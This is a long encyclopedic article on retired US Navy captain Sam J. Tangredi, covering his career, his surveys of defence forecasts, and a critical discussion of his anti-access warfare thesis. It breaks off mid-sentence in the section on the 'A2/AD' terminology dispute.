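# Sam J. Tangredi: naval officer, strategist and professor of future warfare

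## Navy career, education and move into research

Sam J. Tangredi is a retired US Navy captain who writes about how future wars may start and how navies might fight them. Since 2016 he has taught at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, a graduate school for serving officers. He is the first holder of its research chair in future warfare, according to the college's announcement, *US Naval War College establishes Leidos Chair of Future Warfare Studies*. In March 2026 the naval blogger CDR Salamander reported in *Sam Takes the Helm at the Naval War College Review* that Tangredi had also become editor in chief of the college's journal. He has commanded a warship, run the Navy office that drafts many of the service's strategy papers, and surveyed dozens of forecasts to help the Pentagon prepare its 2001 review of defence strategy. This experience in both planning and scholarship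 gives defence readers reason to take his views on future war seriously. Defense Department officials came to call him "the Navy's futurist", according to the author's note at AbeBooks, *Sam J. Tangredi*, which is promotional. He also writes for a wider public, and Defense One's *Author Archive* includes his columns on fleet planning and the war in Ukraine.

### Education

Tangredi earned a bachelor's degree from the US Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland, in 1978. According to the class's own history, *Class of 2028 Reef Points Version of Class of 1978 History*, 949 members graduated on 7 June and another 33 over the next five months, while 527 dropped out, more than in any earlier class.

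Seven years later he earned a master's degree in national security affairs, with distinction, from the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in California. He then earned a doctorate in international relations from the University of Southern California in 1989. These dates come from his U.S. Naval War College faculty profile, *Sam J. Tangredi*.

His master's thesis of December 1985, *Negotiation from weakness*, was about how a country can achieve its security objectives when its strategic forces are inferior to its opponent's. He seems to have kept the subject for his doctorate. A US Department of Energy catalogue holds the abstract of a doctoral thesis titled *Negotiation from weakness: Concept, model, and application to strategic negotiations*. The entry gives no author or date, and it lists the university as "California Univ., Los Angeles", which would normally mean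 UCLA rather than the University of Southern California, where Tangredi studied. But USC is also in Los Angeles, and the title and subject match his earlier work so closely that this is very probably his dissertation.

According to the thesis abstract, a country negotiates from weakness when the elements of its national power put it at a disadvantage in getting what it wants from a particular set of talks. A great power can therefore be weak in one negotiation and strong in the next. The thesis treats the power each side could bring to bear as objective, and the strategies and tactics each side chooses as subjective. A weak negotiator succeeds when good choices cancel out the gap in power.

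The test case was arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1962 to 1972, a decade that ended with the first agreements to limit the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons. The thesis assumes the United States was strategically superior in this period. It finds that the Soviet Union apparently tried the tactics suited to a weaker party, and that by 1972 the perceived balance had reversed.

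This is suggestive but not strong evidence for the model. The Soviet Union also built missiles quickly in the 1960s, so the balance might have shifted whatever its diplomats did. One case cannot separate the two explanations. The abstract's conclusion is only that the concept is a workable way to study unequal negotiations over security.

In his 2013 book *Anti-Access Warfare*, Tangredi returned to the puzzle of how a weaker power might get its way against a stronger one, this time by keeping the stronger power's forces out of a region.

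Before November 2000, Tangredi was also a national security fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Sneider's *Stanford fellows take hard look at their craft* describes the fellowship as a year in which senior officers take classes, attend seminars and do some serious reading. The programme began in 1969 and had taken just over a hundred people by the mid-2000s, about three a year.

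### Sea service and command

Tangredi was a surface warfare officer, trained to operate and eventually command surface ships rather than submarines or aircraft. The biographical note in his *All Possible Wars?* (2000) lists service on a fast frigate, an aircraft carrier, a guided-missile destroyer and a dock landing ship. Frigates and destroyers often protect other vessels. A dock landing ship carries marines, their vehicles and the landing craft that take them ashore. The craft leave through a dock in the stern that the crew can flood.

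He commanded a ship of this last type, USS *Harpers Ferry*, the first of four built to a "cargo variant" of an existing design, with more space for stores and room for two landing hovercraft instead of four. *USS Harpers Ferry*, a chronology on an enthusiasts' site, dates his command from 3 July 1996 to 13 December 1997. He was the ship's second commanding officer and held the rank of commander, one below captain.

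The high point of those seventeen months was the ship's first long deployment, which began in October 1996. *Harpers Ferry* sailed from San Diego with a group of amphibious ships led by USS *Essex*, called at Singapore and Malaysia, and reached the Gulf region in December. It exercised with the Qatari navy and landed a company of marines in Kuwait for a month of training. In January it joined the patrols that stopped and searched merchant ships in the northern Gulf while Iraq was under United Nations sanctions. On the way home it took part in a large exercise with Australian forces in Queensland, and it returned to San Diego on 10 April 1997. Four months of maintenance took up much of his remaining time in command.

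This was ordinary peacetime work, and it depended on access. The marines went ashore in Kuwait unopposed, through a friendly port. Tangredi's later writing on anti-access strategy is about what an amphibious force does when an opponent tries to stop it from landing.

### Staff posts in Washington

Tangredi spent a good part of his career in staff work, which the Navy has traditionally valued less than command. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's senior officer from 1955 to 1961, said, "We believe in command, not staff." Swartz and Duggan (2011) quote the remark in *U.S. Navy Capstone Strategies and Concepts*, their history of Navy strategy documents. By 2000 Tangredi had a formal subspecialty in strategic planning and international negotiations, and he had qualified for "joint" posts, in which officers of the different services work together.

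Tangredi served as special assistant and speechwriter to the Secretary of the Navy, the civilian head of the department that contains the Navy and the Marine Corps. The 2000 author's note places this job "on the Joint Staff", which cannot be quite right, since the Joint Staff works for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. The note probably combined two separate postings. A speechwriter has to turn policy into arguments that a political appointee can defend before Congress or sailors, and soon learns which parts of a strategy are hard to explain.

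He also headed the Strategy and Concepts Branch (N513) of OPNAV, the staff that works on strategy, plans and budgets for the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer. The branch drafts many of the papers explaining the Navy's purpose. In the companion summary to their history, *U.S. Navy Capstone Strategies and Concepts (1970-2010)*, Swartz and Duggan (2011) credit the branch with the Navy's part in *Forward…From the Sea*, a short 1994 statement that stressed keeping combat forces overseas in peacetime. The branch also helped write an operational concept in 1997 and drafted two editions of the *Navy Strategic Planning Guidance*, in August 1999 and April 2000.

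The planning guidance, an example of this work, was meant to influence the future spending decisions of the people who plan, programme and budget for the Department of the Navy. The 55-page first edition was secret, and the 90-page second edition was public. Both identified the specific capabilities of potential adversaries, whereas *Forward…From the Sea* had referred only to unnamed regional threats.

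Swartz and Duggan judge that the guidance had a modest, short-term influence. In the 1980s the branch's predecessor had produced *The Maritime Strategy*, a plan for global war against the Soviet Union that they call highly influential. They acknowledge that such ratings rest on judgement, because too many political, budgetary and personal factors are involved to prove that a document succeeded. They also list at least five drafts from 1998 to 2001 that the Navy abandoned or left unsigned.

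Tangredi's biographies do not date his time in the branch. He had left by November 2000, so if he joined after leaving his ship in December 1997, he would have been there for some of this work. The attack on the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 killed or severely wounded five of the branch's officers, including Captain Bob Dolan, the branch head at the time.

His next known post was at the National Defense University in Washington, which educates officers and officials under the direction of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Tangredi was a senior military fellow in its research arm, the Institute for National Strategic Studies, and belonged to a working group preparing for the second Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR).

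The QDR was a review of American defence strategy, policy and forces that Congress required every four years. Congress wanted the Pentagon to plan further ahead because critics often accused the department of neglecting important matters for urgent ones. The first review, in 1997, opened with assumptions about the threats and kinds of conflict that planners should expect. Congress then had an independent National Defense Panel criticise the review. The panel started from a somewhat different view of the future and had different ideas about what forces the country needed. By 2000 a third body, the US Commission on National Security/21st Century, was producing its own account of the future.

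Tangredi argued that a defence review needs a common baseline, because without one the participants dispute choices "built on completely different sets of assumptions". A service that wants more ships and a service that wants more aircraft can each find a forecast that supports its case. He may well have learned this from his years of drafting papers for budget officers, though he argued it on general grounds.

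The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs sponsored the working group, and Michèle Flournoy, later the Pentagon's head of policy, directed the project. Its job was to frame options on defence strategy, how to decide the size of conventional forces, and what those forces should look like from 2005 to 2010. One of its first tasks was to assess the security environment to 2025, which Tangredi did in *All Possible Wars?*, a survey of existing forecasts. The university's press also published *Globalization and Maritime Power* (2002), a collection he edited on what growing world trade and communications mean for navies.

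### Greece, retirement and consulting

After Washington, Tangredi worked with foreign governments. His U.S. Naval War College profile lists him as US defence and naval attaché to Greece in 2004 and as a director at the Navy International Programs Office in 2005. The profile gives only one year for each post. For his Newport appointments, that is the year he started. If the same were true of Greece, he would have left Athens after about a year, so 2004 may instead be the year he left.

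A defence attaché is a military officer at an embassy who represents his country's armed forces to the host country's and reports home on what he learns. Officers used to planning in Washington can learn in the post that allies have their own priorities. Greek planners, for instance, have long worried most about Turkey, a fellow NATO member.

The International Programs Office manages the Navy's arms sales and technology sharing with other countries. Tangredi set up a directorate there to do the initial planning for the department's cooperation with allies and partners and set its priorities. He also developed a quantitative method for linking each international programme to a policy requirement. In principle, such a method makes an office state the purpose of a ship sale or a training visit before it debates the cost. TechConnect World's 2021 biography, *Sam Tangredi*, lists this post, the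 one in Greece and the OPNAV branch as his main shore assignments.

None of these biographies gives the year he retired, but the best estimate is about 2008. AbeBooks credits him with a "thirty-year naval career", which would run from his graduation in 1978 to 2008, and the U.S. Naval War College dates his first civilian job to 2008. Thirty may be a round number.

That job was with Strategic Insight, a consultancy headquartered in Arlington, Virginia, that specialised in projects with high risk and uncertainty. Tangredi directed its San Diego operations, working on long-range planning, international business development and communications. He also continued his own research, publishing *Futures of War*, a second survey of forecasts, in 2008 and *Anti-Access Warfare* in 2013. The National Interest's *Sam J. Tangredi*, a biography from his consulting years, introduces him by his San Diego job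 and names only the OPNAV branch among his Navy posts.

In 2015 he became founding executive director of the Aegis Institute, a think tank that studied shipbuilding and how the Navy buys and manages its equipment. That year the Naval Institute Press published *Naval Cooperation*, an anthology he edited on how navies work together, the subject he had worked on at the International Programs Office. He joined the Naval War College in October 2016, so he cannot have run the Aegis Institute for long.

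Tangredi moved into research gradually, since he had been publishing throughout his naval career. By November 2000, several years before he left the Navy, he had written more than seventy articles and working papers on defence. Many of his studies appeared in the *Naval War College Review*. In the editor's note that CDR Salamander reproduces, he thanks the journal's successive editors for improving them, and its readers for a dialogue that was useful "even when in great disagreement".

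Tangredi's biographies regularly name two prizes for his writing: the Alfred Thayer Mahan Award for Literary Achievement from the Navy League, a civilian association that supports the sea services, and the Arleigh Burke Prize from the US Naval Institute, the professional society that publishes the magazine *Proceedings*.

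## Surveying forecasts of future war

The working group that Tangredi joined at the National Defense University could draw on more than fifty academic or professional studies of the future that researchers had produced since 1989, roughly the end of the Cold War. But, as Tangredi explained in *All Possible Wars?*, these studies covered different periods, used different methods and often contradicted each other. Many of the researchers had also started afresh, taking little interest in earlier work.

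Some futurists deliberately ignored earlier forecasts, arguing that anyone who built on them would inherit their mistakes. In the 1970s, for example, the successes of the American manned space programme led forecasters to expect permanent colonies on the Moon by 1990 and missions to Mars by 2000. They understood the technology well enough, but did not foresee that politicians and the public would lose interest in paying for it. Tangredi thought that forecasters should study such mistakes and the optimism that produced them, so he compared existing forecasts instead of making his own.

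### How the survey worked

Tangredi chose 36 studies as his primary sources. He wanted at least one from each kind of organisation that influences American defence planning, including Congress, the White House, the intelligence agencies, the armed services, research institutes, campaigning groups and the political opposition. Fourteen came from outside government. Each study had to come from a reputable source and cover the whole security environment, rather than a single trend such as population growth. It also had to date from 1996 or later, because he assumed that the 1997 defence review had taken account of anything older. He allowed two exceptions.

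Tangredi sometimes struggled to find a representative view. The Navy had not sponsored any work on the future since the mid-1990s, so he used a 1995 analysis by a group of its officers and a personal essay by the Secretary of the Navy.

He summarised each study and sorted its contents by threats, expected kinds of conflict and the "drivers", such as ideology or new technology, that might cause wars. He then built matrices showing whether each study supported a given view, did not support it or did not discuss it. He recorded sixteen consensus points, where most studies agreed, and nine points of divergence, where there was no clear majority.

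Tangredi then compared these findings with more than 300 other sources, most of them specialised, to see whether the consensus held across the wider literature and whether he had missed any dissent. This was a reasonable way to check whether the 36 studies were typical, but it could not show that they were right, since the additional authors were following the same events and probably reading each other's work.

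The studies also made different kinds of claim. An estimate projects near-future events from present conditions, such as industrial production or the size of an army. A forecast follows trends further ahead and relies on experts to judge which will last. A scenario describes one plausible future among several, so that planners can look for decisions that would be sound in all of them. Because a scenario can only be judged plausible or implausible, it is awkward to count one as a vote. For example, the main dissent on whether a hostile alliance would form came from a scenario by Jacquelyn Davis and Michael Sweeney, who thought that scenario was perhaps the least likely of their set to develop by 2025.

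### What most of the studies expected

The table below paraphrases the sixteen consensus points, which are not Tangredi's own predictions, and gives the main dissent or qualification he recorded for each. He stated each point in one sentence in *Future Security Environment 2001-2025* (2001), a summary for the journal *The Submarine Review*. "Weapons of mass destruction" means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

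| Expected in 2001–2025 | Dissent or qualification |
|---|---|
| 1. No ideology will rival democracy as communism did | The political scientist Samuel Huntington saw a cultural challenge, above all from Islam |
| 2. No rival coalition will challenge the United States militarily | China might lead a loose coalition with a weaker Russia |
| 3. No other country will be able to sustain conventional forces worldwide | China might become an equal within Asia |
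| 4. Economic rivalry will not lead to war | Closer economic ties may create more friction |
| 5. Regional powers may challenge the United States militarily | Studies disagreed about which ones, and some thought deterrence could work |
| 6. More states will fail, but the United States can choose whether to intervene | Intervention often makes matters worse |
| 7. Threats from terrorists and other non-state groups will grow gradually | They may grow exponentially |
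| 8. Advanced military technology will spread | Some wanted stronger controls, but nobody disputed the trend |
| 9. Militarily useful intelligence, mainly satellite images, will be on sale | Sellers may not cut off an enemy in wartime |
| 10. The United States will keep its overall lead in military technology | It trains too few engineers and spends too much on old systems |
| 11. Any technological surprise will probably come from the United States or an ally | Planners should still guard against a hostile one |
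| 12. The United States will keep control of the seas and air | Complacency and ageing equipment could erode its lead |
| 13. Regional powers will try to keep American forces out of their regions | They may lack the means before 2025 |
| 14. Large-scale combat with American forces is likely to include weapons of mass destruction | The American nuclear arsenal may deter their use |
| 15. The American homeland will become more vulnerable to unconventional attack | Attackers may fear uniting the country against them |
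| 16. Information warfare will become more important | Manoeuvre and overwhelming force will matter just as much |

Tangredi reports which view most sources held but seldom how large the majority was. This makes it hard to tell a narrow majority from a near-unanimous one, except on points like the spread of military technology, where he says that no source disagreed.

### Open questions and wild cards

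Four of the nine divergences concerned the nature of war. The studies disagreed about whether two major regional wars might break out at about the same time, and whether precision weapons would make war less deadly or ethnic hatred would make it more brutal. They also differed on whether American troops would mainly face conventional armies or chaos in cities, and whether fighting would spread into space.

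Some authors thought a military equal to America's was bound to emerge after 2025, while others thought that preparing for one would help to create it. They also disagreed about whether the United States could defend its overseas bases and whether its existing forces could break through a regional power's defences with tolerable losses. The remaining disagreements were about how much nuclear deterrence would still matter and whether conventional force could deter terrorists.

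Several of these disputes stemmed from disagreements over spending. The Pentagon planned its forces around two overlapping regional wars, one in Korea and one in the Gulf. The National Defense Panel, which had criticised the 1997 review, wanted to relax this standard and spend more on new kinds of forces. Tangredi found that critics of the standard gave little detailed reasoning for why two wars could not coincide. An aggressor might well wait until the United States was busy elsewhere. He noted that even if Congress told the armed forces not to prepare for two conflicts, two crises could still occur.

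He treated wild cards separately. These are unforeseen events that would fundamentally change the security environment, and planners can imagine them but not predict them. He described seven:

- a standing United Nations army that displaces American influence
- a decision by Congress to let regular troops police the country
- worldwide economic collapse
- cascading environmental disasters
- the early arrival of a military near-equal
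- the collapse or hostile takeover of an important ally
- the rise of neo-fascism or ethnic hatred as a powerful ideology

Some of these leave a defence department with little to do. If the Pentagon openly prepared for an economic collapse, for instance, it would undermine confidence in the economy. It might also have to plan against current allies impoverished by the collapse.

Tangredi combined the consensus points into a baseline scenario for planners. The main danger in it is a regional power with readily identifiable armed forces. This power cannot match the United States globally, so it tries to keep American forces away, threatens limited attacks on the American homeland and tries to sway American public opinion. It hopes for a favourable settlement rather than a decisive victory. If it uses chemical or biological weapons, it aims them at forces and bases, because mass civilian deaths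 might unite Americans as Pearl Harbor did in 1941. American troops also intervene in some failed states, but this is not their main job.

He supplemented this baseline with five events worth hedging against: the eventual rise of a near-equal rival, an alliance of regional competitors, an opponent's leap into space warfare, the loss of a key ally, and a "world of warriors" in which irregular fighters matter more than armies. A hedge could be a reserve, such as tanks that the expected wars would not require, or adaptable equipment, such as long-range aircraft that do not need bases in the region.

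### How the forecasts turned out

The forecast period ended in December 2025. By then the consensus had a mixed record, and it did best where the wording was narrow.

The forecast of attacks on the US homeland proved correct. On 11 September 2001, ten months after the survey appeared, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. In a 1999 report, one of the survey's primary sources, the US Commission on National Security/21st Century had warned that Americans would probably die on American soil, "possibly in large numbers". But most studies had focused chiefly on chemical and biological weapons, and the hijackers used airliners. The dissenters who expected attackers to hold back for fear of another Pearl Harbor were wrong. The attacks also counted against a view Tangredi had reported in discussing deterrence, that effective terrorist groups "tend not to be crazy or self-destructive",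 since all nineteen hijackers died carrying out their plan.

The forecast about ideology is harder to judge. Jihadism shaped two decades of American policy. The Islamic State declared a caliphate in 2014 and attracted tens of thousands of foreign recruits before losing its last territory in Syria in 2019. Huntington's dissent therefore deserves some credit, unlike the sources that thought Islamic fundamentalism was already waning. Still, no major power adopted the ideology, and it never had the worldwide reach of communism. The consensus was much more wrong in expecting democracy to keep spreading. Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights and civil liberties, recorded a net decline in global freedom every year from 2006 to 2024.

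Davis and Sweeney's scenario of an assertive China aligned with a weaker, authoritarian Russia now looks more accurate than the majority view on rival coalitions. China and Russia announced a partnership with "no limits" in February 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in 2024 and sent troops to fight for it. These countries have not formed a single alliance or gone to war with the United States together, so the consensus is still correct if read strictly. But the studies' argument that trade with the West would make such alignments unattractive has proved wrong.

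The definition of a "peer competitor" matters even more. Tangredi used the term for a country able to send large forces to any region and keep them supplied. China could not do this by 2025, so the consensus was correct. Yet the Pentagon's 2018 defence strategy put long-term competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. The best guide to this change was a dissent from the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military balances. It described a China that could project power across Asia, or at least prevent the United States from doing so.

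Control of the seas followed a similar course. Tangredi's table of ocean-going fleets for August 1999 lists 316 American ships and 141 Chinese ones. By 2020 the Pentagon counted about 350 Chinese ships and submarines against 293 American. The two counts use different rules, and American ships are generally larger, but China's fleet clearly grew relative to America's. The consensus was that a competitor would need at least twenty years to match the American fleet in numbers and sophistication, and China passed it in about twenty, though only in numbers. The United States still had the strongest navy on the open ocean in 2025, but its control was less secure closer to shore. From late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, drove much of the world's merchant shipping away from the Red Sea despite American naval patrols and air strikes.

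The expectation that large-scale combat would involve weapons of mass destruction proved wrong in its clearest test, the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq used none, but inspectors later found that it had no stockpiles, so the war provides little evidence about deterrence.

The war that followed also fitted the baseline scenario poorly. American troops defeated Iraq's army in weeks and then fought insurgents for years, as they did in Afghanistan until 2021. General Charles Krulak, a former head of the Marine Corps, had described a war more like this, the "three-block war", in which troops fight, keep the peace and help refugees within three neighbouring city blocks. Tangredi had listed this as a divergence, so the survey at least presented the possibility to planners.

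The dissenters did better than the majority on China and on hostile alignments, but not on every question. Stratfor, a private forecasting firm, saw growing potential for conflict between the United States and Japan, which instead became closer allies. The dissenters also took opposite positions on some questions, including how fast threats to the homeland would grow, so one of them was always likely to look right afterwards, but a planner in 2000 would have needed some way to choose between them.

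### The second survey

The book's reception was also mixed. An editor's note to *Future Security Environment 2001-2025* says that the book "attracted considerable attention". But Martin (2010), in the review *Futures of War*, reports that Tangredi freely admitted its target audience had largely ignored it. Both may be true if specialists read the book but the officials running the defence review did not use it. The timing did not help, as the Pentagon published its review on 30 September 2001, under a new administration and less than three weeks after the 11 September attacks. The Pentagon's review shifted planning away from specific threats and towards the capabilities that any opponent might have, which left less need for an agreed forecast.

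Tangredi repeated the exercise in *Futures of War* (2008), which covers 2010 to 2035 and uses forty main studies, checked against almost 400 other sources. Like the earlier survey, it sets out points of consensus and the dissents from them, points of divergence, wild cards, and a baseline scenario with hedges. The publisher describes the hedges partly as protection against group-think among defence planners. Martin calls the book a synthesis of competing predictions rather than a standard attempt to predict the near future of warfare, and hopes it will escape its predecessor's fate.

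### Shared error and the case for hedging

Group-think is the most serious problem for a survey of this kind. Averaging 36 independent guesses would cut their random error to about a sixth, but it would not correct a mistaken assumption that all 36 share. The studies in the first survey were not independent. The 1997 defence review relied on an early version of *Global Trends 2010*, an intelligence assessment, and the White House's 1998 security strategy then copied passages from the review. Tangredi counted all three among his primary sources.

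Many of the studies assumed that North and South Korea would unify by 2025. Tangredi pointed out that, by every conceivable trend, the North should already have collapsed but had not. He also noted that the 1997 review was almost alone in still treating it as a major military threat. The North tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and Korea was still divided in 2025.

Later writing on forecasts of war suggests that such errors are common. A contributor to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* (2018) argues that futurists often go wrong by extrapolating in a straight line from current data, and quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman's remark that projections are "about the present as much as about the future". The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Future of War*, a review of Freedman's book, notes that the conflicts after the fall of the Berlin Wall surprised both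 realists, who explain world politics mainly by competition for power, and their critics. If rival schools can miss the same thing, choosing sources from a wide range of organisations only partly solves the problem.

Tangredi warned that forecasts come to seem certain through repetition, and his main example was Britain's Ten-Year Rule. From 1919 to 1932 the British cabinet told the armed services to assume that they would not fight a major war for at least ten years. This was defensible in 1919, with Germany defeated and exhausted. But in 1928 the government made the ten years restart each day, and the rule became a way to hold down spending, with nobody seriously re-examining the assumption behind it. Tangredi concluded that the value of an assessment of the future depends on how easily planners can update it.

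His case for hedging is stronger than his case for consensus. At least three of the five events he wanted to hedge against had become serious American concerns by 2025: China's military rise, cooperation between hostile states, and irregular war. A fourth, war in space, became more likely when China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007. Some of this success comes from breadth, since five loosely worded dangers will cover a good deal of what happens over 25 years. Hedges also cost money, and he gave no probabilities that a budget officer could use to decide which to buy first.

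Tangredi suggested that growing dissent on a consensus point may mean a related wild card is becoming more likely. Planners would have to repeat the survey to notice this, which helps justify the second book.

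## Anti-access warfare as a strategy

Most forecasters in the 2000 survey expected regional powers to try to keep American forces out of their regions. Tangredi wrote a book about this, *Anti-Access Warfare: Countering A2/AD Strategies* (2013), and returned to it in articles over the following decade.

An anti-access strategy aims to keep a stronger outside power from entering, or staying in, a contested region. Area denial aims to limit what that power's forces can do once they are inside. Military writers often combine the two as "A2/AD". The Pentagon's 2012 concept for overcoming them separates them mainly by range. *Challenges to American Access*, a summary from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists satellites, ballistic missiles, cyber attacks and foreign paramilitaries among the longer-range anti-access means.

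In *CNO vs A2AD* (2017), Tangredi describes anti-access as a strategy in which combat is only one part, and area denial as a set of tactics that can serve this strategy or a different one. In his view, if a defender has to fall back on area denial, particularly on land, the attacker has already won the anti-access phase.

Iran has prepared for both anti-access and area denial. In *Iran's Anti-Access and Area Denial Strategy Is Cruder Than China's* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Brigadier Anil Raman describes how Iran threatens the bases from which American forces would set out and the straits leading into the Persian Gulf and the Red Sea. These threats are anti-access, while attacks on warships already inside the Gulf are area denial.

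### The thesis and its five elements

In *Anti-Access Warfare*, Tangredi argues that weaker powers have routinely used anti-access strategies against stronger ones throughout history, although many commentators treated anti-access as a product of new missiles and sensors after the Cold War. He also argues that these strategies have mostly failed against a stronger maritime power. He concludes that naval forces are the key to breaking the "great walls" of countries like Iran and China, while some analysts thought that modern weapons had made navies too vulnerable to use near a hostile coast.

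The strategy makes sense for a country that expects to lose a long war. Saddam Hussein captured Kuwait in 1990 but could not hold it once the United States and its allies had built up their forces nearby. A defender who has learned from this tries to prevent the build-up or win before it is complete, and then persuade the outside power to accept the result.

Tangredi derived five elements of anti-access warfare from two wars, the Persian invasion of Greece in 480 BC and the Gulf War of 1991. Tangredi (2018), in *Antiaccess Warfare as Strategy*, restates them:

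1. The defender believes that its opponent is strategically superior, which is why it adopts the strategy.
2. Geography is the most important physical factor, because distance and narrow passages delay the attacker and give the defender time to wear it down.
3. The sea, including the air above it, is usually the main battleground.
4. Information and intelligence are critical, and so is deception.
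5. Extrinsic events, meaning events in other places or of a non-military kind, determine the outcome.

Imperial Japan is his fullest example. It wanted the Dutch East Indies and as much of China as it could take, and the American-held Philippines and Guam lay in between. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had spent time in the United States and knew that its industry could outproduce Japan's. He said he could guarantee victory for only six months. He hoped to destroy the American fleet and cut the route to Australia, so that the United States would decide that fighting its way back was not worth the losses and would negotiate.

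The Pacific's distances helped Japan, which added a barrier of fortified islands. Tangredi thinks Japan could hardly have adopted an anti-access strategy without those islands. The barrier also made the war mainly a naval one. The US Navy breached it at Midway in June 1942 and then, with the Marines, dismantled it piece by piece.

Japan also relied on deception, negotiating in Washington while its carriers sailed for Pearl Harbor. The advantage did not last, since American codebreakers learned of the planned attack on Midway in time to prepare an ambush. Tangredi distinguishes such military surprise from strategic deception, which misleads a country's top leaders over a long period. He thinks the latter has served anti-access defenders best. He has since taken up the deception of AI systems.

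For the fifth element he points to Japan's 1940 alliance with Germany, which he says can only be understood as an effort to help draw the United States into the European war and away from the Pacific. That claim is too strong. The partners promised to help each other if a country not yet in the war attacked one of them, and historians usually see this promise as an attempt to deter the United States from fighting at all.

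The diversion happened anyway, when Germany declared war on the United States four days after Pearl Harbor and American leaders gave priority to defeating Germany, but Japan still lost. Tangredi's explanation is that the attack ended any American interest in a settlement, the opposite of what Yamamoto wanted. That is plausible, but it means that even a world war on another continent was not enough to save an anti-access defender.

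### Why he ranks extrinsic events first

Tangredi nonetheless calls extrinsic events the most important of the five elements and the one analysts notice least. His research suggests that most anti-access defenders outlast the stronger power rather than defeat it in combat. The stronger power quits when something it cares about more comes up elsewhere and the war no longer seems worth fighting. In the book he blames failed attempts to break through anti-access defenses on "a wavering of the out-of-area state's commitment", not on weapons or clever tactics.

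Tangredi's oldest case is the Persian king Xerxes's invasion of Greece. Xerxes had already captured and burned Athens when the Greek fleet under Themistocles beat the Persian fleet at Salamis. Xerxes's army was so large that it depended on supplies brought by sea, which the Greeks could now cut off. But Tangredi holds that Xerxes gave up because he believed revolts were brewing in his empire, which the Greeks had helped to stir up.

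Fear of revolt may explain why Xerxes went home, but he left a large army in Greece. The Greeks still had to win a major land battle to end the invasion, and they destroyed that army at Plataea in 479 BC.

Elizabeth I of England fits his argument better, because she set out to create trouble for Spain elsewhere. For more than two decades, mostly in a time of nominal peace, she:

- helped pay for the Dutch revolt against Spanish rule
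- let English privateers loose on Spain's colonies in the Caribbean
- pretended to consider marriage in order to prevent an alliance between France and Spain

Tangredi argues that this effectively bankrupted Spain and had already weakened it when the first Armada reached the Channel in 1588. Philip II could never assemble enough force to get past the English fleet and land his veteran troops, who would have faced poorly trained local levies. Elizabeth added to his costs, but Philip first defaulted on his debts in 1557, the year before she became queen.

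The definition of an extrinsic event causes more difficulty than either case. Tangredi defines it as an event that happens outside the contested region, or does not involve military force, yet significantly affects the stronger power's decisions. Because the definition requires this effect, nobody can find an extrinsic event that failed to matter.

The "or" also makes the category broad enough to include an election, a rise in fuel prices or a public tired of casualties. When a great power withdraws with its army intact, a historian can nearly always find such an event afterwards. The region's boundary is unclear too. Spain's army in the Low Countries, which Elizabeth helped to tie down, was also the army meant to cross the Channel and invade England.

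A testable version would drop the effect from the definition and leave out losses that the defender inflicts by fighting. Researchers could then compare stronger powers that had serious trouble elsewhere with those that did not. If both groups gave up equally often, Tangredi would be wrong. He has not made this comparison, and Japan's defeat would count against him. His advice that planners should look beyond the battlefield is sensible either way, but "determinative" is a much stronger claim than his cases can support.

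### The choice of cases and the reviews

The book examines three anti-access victories and three defeats. The victories are England's defence against the Armada, the Ottoman defence of the Dardanelles in 1915 and the Battle of Britain in 1940. The defeats are Germany's defence of occupied Europe in 1944, Japan's Pacific war and Argentina's attempt to hold the Falkland Islands in 1982. Tangredi then applies the five elements to possible wars with China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

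These cases mostly fit the thesis. In all three defeats, as in the Gulf War, the attacker was the stronger maritime power. Of the three victories, only the Dardanelles is a clear exception, because the Ottomans held off Britain and France, two of the world's leading naval powers. But an author chose these six wars, three wins and three losses, so they cannot show how often the strategy fails.

Vietnam is conspicuously missing from the wars Tangredi studies. In 2018 he mentioned it, along with Korea, as a war in which the weaker side did not beat the United States on the battlefield. But North Vietnam still won, even though its opponent had the strongest navy in the world. Studying wars also misses successful deterrence, because an anti-access strategy works best when the stronger power decides to stay away and no war takes place.

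In *The Next Warm War*, a separate study of past campaigns, Impson considers any theory that relies on cases from before nuclear weapons "inherently flawed". This seems too sweeping, since distance and supply still matter. Two of Impson's own three cases, the Soviet navy's plans for the North Atlantic and China's current posture, never led to a battle that could test them. Still, the defender had no nuclear weapons in any of the wars that Tangredi uses to build and test his model, while China, Russia and North Korea all have them.

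Reviewers mostly liked the book. In *Anti-Access Warfare*, a review for the US Air Force journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, the air force officer Modinger praised the book's direct prose and its attack on people who expect technology to transform war. He noticed a "nautical bias" but did not find it distracting. He thought the North Korean and Russian chapters stretched the framework too far.

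The two criticisms are related, since a war between the United States and Russia in central Eurasia would be much less naval. Tangredi has a fair reply where the United States is concerned, because oceans separate it from every likely war and most of its equipment has to travel by ship, as it did to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991. But this reply doesn't apply to anti-access in general. Egypt's "missile wall" of 1973, one of Impson's cases, was on land and held off Israeli aircraft for a time.

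In *Anti-Access Warfare*, a review for the Australian Naval Institute, Gilbert thought the five elements held up well across the cases. He added that this might not surprise critics, who could call the elements "motherhood statements", or platitudes nobody would dispute. He also considered anti-access just a new term for strategic-level sea denial, the older naval idea of stopping an enemy from using the sea. That seems right for the fighting, but sea denial does not normally include political tactics such as stirring up revolts or feigning interest in marriage.

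A reviewer on the blog The Tides of History enjoyed the book but wanted more detail on how each historical strategy had succeeded or failed. The reviewer also found the last chapter's treatment of new ideas, such as basing forces at sea, too cursory.

### The dispute over "A2/AD"

Tangredi dislikes the acronym in his subtitle and says it is there only because the publisher insisted. LaGrone (2016), in *CNO Richardson*, quotes a defence analyst who dates the term to the late 1990s and early 2000s. It spread as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment studied China's growing ability to hit distant targets.

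Admiral John Richardson, then the Navy's senior officer, announced in October 2016 that the Navy would stop using it as a stand-alone term. Richardson, in *Deconstructing A2AD*, complained that some people meant a family of technologies by it, others a strategy, and others a zone that ships could not enter. He gave four reasons for dropping it:

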